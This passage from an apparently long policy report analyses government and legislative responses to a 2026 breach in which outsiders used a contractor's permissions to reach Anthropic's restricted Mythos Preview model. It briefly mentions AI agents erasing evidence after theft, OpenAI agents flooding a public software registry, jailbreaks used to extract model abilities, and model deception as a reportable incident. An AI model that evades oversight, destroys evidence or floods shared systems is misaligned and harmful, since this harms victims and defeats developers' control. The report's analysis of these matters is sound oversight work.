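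No public report traces any attack to the April breach. This offers limited reassurance, because an exploit carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it. CrowdStrike could identify the models used in South Korea because it had the attacker's sessions. If someone had obtained an exploit from Mythos Preview in April and used it in July, the victim would have seen a break-in through an unknown flaw and might never have learned where the exploit came from. Anthropic's records of what the group asked for would be much better evidence.

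### Why there was no larger attack

No catastrophe has followed, and the possible explanations imply different policies. People may have exaggerated the danger, defenders may have repaired enough flaws in time, or intruders may already be inside systems undetected. The attacks may also have been slow to start, since criminals need time to adopt new tools and the Korean and Indian campaigns became public only in the autumn.

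If the fear was excessive, capable models should keep failing against realistic targets. AISI's planned tests with active defenders would be good evidence of whether they do, especially if the institute tried the same network with and without defences. The Korean attacks count against the view that AI adds little danger, because the attacker succeeded without a restricted model. They still fit the narrower view that AI mostly endangers firms that neglect basic security.

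If patching worked, attackers should be trying as hard as ever but succeeding less often at firms that patched. A fall in successful attacks would not be enough evidence by itself, because attackers might simply have tried less. Decoy servers, which researchers leave vulnerable on purpose, help because they record attempts as well as successes. Many attacks on decoys but few successful ones on real firms would suggest that patching made a difference, while few of either would suggest that attackers never came in large numbers.

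South Korea has the data for a more direct comparison, but regulators have not published how many of the 16 victims were among the 23% of firms where inspectors found basic deficiencies. If those deficiencies made no difference, the number should be about four. A much higher number would be strong evidence that basic repairs protect banks, although regulators would have to allow for the possibility that inspectors looked more closely at firms that had just been hacked.

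Undiscovered intrusions are the hardest to rule out. The Korean victim count more than doubled within two weeks as firms checked their systems, so several victims had either not known about the intrusions or not reported them. *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026) reports an Indian agency's warning that attackers were using AI agents to erase digital evidence after stealing money. Spies have even more reason than thieves to stay hidden, and TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found that state-aligned groups used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of the year.

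Investigators could test this by dating the intrusions they find. If many of the intrusions discovered in 2027 began between April and November 2026, attackers were active in those months without being noticed. If thorough searches find nothing at banks with complete, tamper-proof logs, that would suggest few intrusions were missed. A bank without such logs can't learn much from finding nothing.

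Even a clear rise in intrusions would not prove that Mythos Preview or its rivals caused it. Break-ins in which a person actively works inside a financial firm's network had already increased by 43% over two years, according to CrowdStrike's *Now Live* (2026), whose analysis ends a week before Anthropic announced the model. To detect an effect of AI, researchers would have to compare later figures with that earlier growth and look for changes in what AI should affect most, such as the time between a patch and its first exploit or the number of firms one attacker can hit at once.

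## Whether later government measures addressed the failure

The April breach was a failure to control who could use a model. Outsiders used a contractor's permissions to reach Mythos Preview, and Anthropic apparently did not notice for two weeks. In the following months, the White House issued a memorandum and an executive order on advanced AI, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's newer models, and members of Congress proposed several laws. None of these measures appears to cite the breach, and few would have prevented it.

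### Four tools and the April breach

Tests before release, which Senator Warner wanted to make compulsory, show officials what a model can do but reveal nothing about a contractor's account.

Limits on foreign access restrict users by nationality or location. Nobody has published the nationalities of the April group, and one member had legitimate permissions through work. If that person was American, a ban on foreign users would not have stopped the group from getting in this way.

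Security standards for AI companies and their vendors come closest to addressing what went wrong. They could require the tighter account controls that House members proposed as voluntary measures in May.

A duty to report incidents could have forced Anthropic in April to tell an official body when the access began, how many people had it and what they asked the model to do, details that Anthropic still has not made public. Such a duty cannot stop the first intrusion, however, and a company can report only what it has noticed.

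| Tool | What it controls | Would it have helped in April? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | What officials know about a model's abilities | Hardly, since they had already heard about them from Anthropic |
| Limits on foreign access | Which nationalities or countries can use a model | Only by chance |
| Security standards for companies and vendors | Who can open a model, and how | Yes, if they cover accounts as well as weights |
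| Duty to report incidents | Who hears about a failure, and how soon | Only afterwards, and only if unauthorised use counts as an incident |

### The memorandum of 23 April

Two days after Bloomberg's story, the White House published a memorandum on distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. The memorandum, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, was not a response to the breach. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* describes the problem it addressed as campaigns, mostly from China, that used proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. The Associated Press story in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) gives the same reason for the memorandum.

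On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill on the same subject, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The breach almost certainly did not prompt the vote, because committees usually schedule votes in advance and Bloomberg's story was less than a day old.

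The two problems overlap a little. People who distil a model through proxy accounts and people who borrow a contractor's permissions both use access that a company gave to someone else, and better identity checks could catch some of each. But distillers need very many answers from the model, which can expose them, while a few hobbyists building websites would not stand out. Sanctions on Chinese companies would not have deterred the hobbyists either.

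### The executive order of 2 June

In early May the administration seemed to be moving towards compulsory testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that on 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The next day Kevin Hassett said that officials were studying an order that would let companies release risky models only after they had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA approves medicines in the United States). By that evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had backed away from the idea, according to Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (2026).

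President Trump was due to sign a draft executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order signed on 2 June, relies on developers to participate voluntarily. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

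The order mentions neither the breach nor vendors. It has developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, which would affect who joins a programme like Project Glasswing, but the April group got in through a firm that worked for Anthropic. Developers can attach "insider-risk" conditions when they give the government a model, but the order sets no matching conditions for a developer's own staff and contractors.

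Another part of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The April group instead got into a computer system in order to use AI. The order also tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI during a break-in to further another crime, but the group used the model to build a simple website, which isn't a crime.

The order does more for small banks. It instructs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

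In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in the voluntary design if major developers stayed out or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. It added that government systems holding sensitive details about models could themselves attract attackers.

The same paper describes a second presidential document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June, which comes closer to addressing the April breach. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. Their work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical help. As the paper describes it, the memorandum does not set a standard that companies must meet.

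*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 4 August officials had finished the voluntary framework and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not plan to publish it. The framework may contain rules on guarding access to a restricted model, but only the companies invited to take part can check.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

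Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No copy of the directive appears to be public. The fullest official account is in a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration on 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office. The department used a rarely invoked power and cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

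Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Amazon had told Treasury Secretary Bessent about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could expose its hacking abilities. People disagree about whether this was the whole reason. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions theories that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and that the administration was continuing its earlier quarrel with Anthropic. Albergotti's unnamed source also said a China-linked group was suspected of having access to Mythos.

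The Korean and Chinese explanations concern who had the model, so they are closer to the April failure than Amazon's warning is. Jailbreaks are usually carried out by people who are allowed to use the model, and stronger safeguards on its answers would not have kept the April group out. None of the published explanations for the June order gives the April breach as the reason.

A similar order in April would have stopped the group from using Mythos Preview only if Anthropic had shut out everyone, including the defenders, as it did under the later order. If the company had been able to check nationalities and keep the model running for Americans, an American contractor could still have given friends access.

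The government reversed itself within three weeks. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected partners, all of them American, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU was offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later. The think tank considered the unpredictability a danger because banks and governments in different countries would need to cooperate in a shared crisis. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said of the episode that it is "never a good idea to have one option."

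The order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that this did not cover export controls. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict the models without contradicting the order's wording. Critics called the result a licensing system by another name, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but they objected to secret and unpredictable decisions, which they thought would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. They asked the administration nine questions, including which legal powers it was using, who made the decisions, how a company could appeal, and how officials distinguished an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They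 also wanted Congress to replace improvised orders with a public framework set out in law.

The senators' nine questions are all about how the government restricts models. They did not mention the April breach or ask how companies keep outsiders from accessing a model that is already restricted.

### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The European Union already has a binding law on advanced models, the AI Act, which can apply to American companies. The Act was difficult to apply in April because Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview in Europe.

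The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market and AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Shortly before the breach became public, the law firm CMS considered how the Act applied to Mythos Preview in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. CMS had little doubt that the model was powerful enough for the Act's strictest rules, but it was unsure whether they would apply if someone used a model blocked in Europe to attack European computers. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

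The exemption became less useful as Anthropic expanded. Fable 5 has been available to the public worldwide since 1 July, so the Act very likely applies to it, but it remains doubtful that the Act ever applied to Mythos Preview.

Even if it did, the breach might not have counted as a reportable incident. Makers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody has accused the April group of causing any of these.

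The European Commission's guidelines are broader and also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that these guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and that the Commission's examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights. Unauthorised use through a contractor is arguably a breach "related to the model". A company could reply that the breach was not serious, because nobody was hurt and the weights were not copied.

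Companies have already interpreted the duty differently, or at least applied it unevenly. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face in July but did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the makers of such models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover.

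The Act also requires these companies to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. That duty covers more than model weights, so it could include a contractor's permissions. For a model clearly on the European market, it is probably the strongest existing legal basis for asking the questions the breach raised.

### Obernolte's federal bill

The most detailed proposal in the United States is a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. They presented it as part of a broader framework for AI law, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

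The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large AI developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The bill defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute, in specified ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Helping someone build a cyber weapon is one of those ways. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its plan. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough.

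A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Commerce Department official. It could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. If the breach had been such an incident and Anthropic had first learned of it from Bloomberg on 21 April, the report would have been due by 24 April.

The breach probably would not have qualified as a critical safety incident under the bill. The first incident on the bill's list is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or copying, and nobody has reported that the April group accessed the weights. The others are loss of control over a model, deception by a model against its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which happened in April. The bill's explicit security duty also covers only weights, since the plan must explain how the company protects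 unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

The bill could reach vendors less directly in two ways. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the plans and could add controls on outside accounts. The annual auditor would also examine the company's internal controls, including who is responsible for making its contractors follow the plan. If Anthropic's plan had promised to restrict contractors' accounts, an auditor might have found the overly broad permissions before the hobbyists did, but without that promise the auditor would have had no commitment to check them against.

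California's existing law would have helped even less. Under SB 53, as LawAI explains, a developer has to report the theft of a powerful model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. LawAI wants the state to drop that condition, but its proposed list of reportable incidents still covers access to weights, not the use of a restricted model. However, it also proposes requiring developers to report near misses and anything else they believe matters for public safety or national security. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it would have struggled to argue that two weeks of unauthorised use did not matter.

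Obernolte's federal bill could stop states from closing this gap. According to a summary by BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting and audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would give an intervention like June's a firmer legal basis.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

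### The dispute over compulsion

Dario Amodei wants a law that goes further. In June he called for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for legislation:

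- compulsory risk assessments;
- outside testing and audits;
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access like that of employees;
- a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI;
- measures to control the overall pace of development.

Amodei's main reason is competition. A company that slows down to run more tests may lose customers to one that does not, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, according to the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

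Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. A large company can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a small rival, and Anthropic would help shape rules that its competitors had to follow. After an earlier essay by Amodei in September, Sacks had already asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

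Amodei has a reasonable answer on the pace of development, because a company that slows down alone may only fall behind. Sacks's question is harder to answer on access. Anthropic could have restricted its contractors' accounts in April without a law or an agreement with OpenAI, and would have lost few, if any, customers. A better argument for compulsion here is that a company does not bear all the harm from a leak. If an intruder uses a restricted model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, so the company may spend too little on preventing it.

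Dave Karpf, another critic, thinks Amodei's plans are too weak. His article *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and bank supervisors. Supervisors can influence a bank because the government can punish it, but voluntary evaluators have no such power behind them. Karpf's longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), also points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

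Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary arrangement. Amodei has since asked for a law, but most existing measures are still voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit of internal controls could well cover contractors' accounts, if the company chooses to include them.

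John Bailey argued for light coordination on 8 May, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. None of these plans existed yet, and he was arguing against approving AI models the way medicines are approved. He reasoned that medicines are stable products that regulators understand well, whereas an AI system may behave differently in use than in tests. Bailey thought the government's real problem was a lack of information. He said it needed earlier reports from AI companies, a stronger testing centre at the Commerce Department, and faster access to such models for CISA, the NSA and operators of critical infrastructure.

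This would have helped with the surprise that Mythos Preview caused in Washington, which was Bailey's subject. It would have done little about the breach, which the article does not mention. Giving more defenders faster access would also create more accounts to guard.

Riki Parikh, in The Washington Times, supported a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced models before deployment, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Parikh also suggested making Project Glasswing a legal requirement, with advance notice to the government and early access for vetted defenders. Anthropic had voluntarily provided both the notice and the early access in April, but outsiders still gained access to Mythos Preview.

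Helen Toner, who heads a technology research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, came closer to addressing the failure. She told Axios that companies could misuse unreleased models internally or leak them to adversaries, so public release was the wrong point for the main safety check. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. These assessments could include a list of everyone who can use the models.

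### Whether any proposal covers vendors

The House members' letter of 13 May is still the only American proposal found that names third-party vendor environments, and the measures it proposes are voluntary. Among proposals for binding rules, the closest is Anthropic's own June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says that developers should "secure their whole development environment" against threats from outside and inside the company. A contractor that evaluates unreleased models arguably works in that environment. But the passage starts from the danger to model weights and training systems, and a developer could read it as excluding a vendor's own computers.

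The five elements Amodei listed in November do not include security, and some would give more outsiders access to unreleased models. Amodei wants every leading company to admit evaluators and auditors, and the April group reportedly got in through an evaluation firm. These outsiders may well find careless permissions, but their own accounts will also need protection. Obernolte's bill partly addresses this risk by letting companies require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy material.

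Congress could cover the April failure by adding unauthorised use of a restricted model to that bill's list of critical safety incidents. Without the word "restricted", officials would receive too many reports to handle, because people often share passwords for public chatbots. A matching change to the security duty would make companies explain how they control every account that can open a restricted model, including contractors' accounts.
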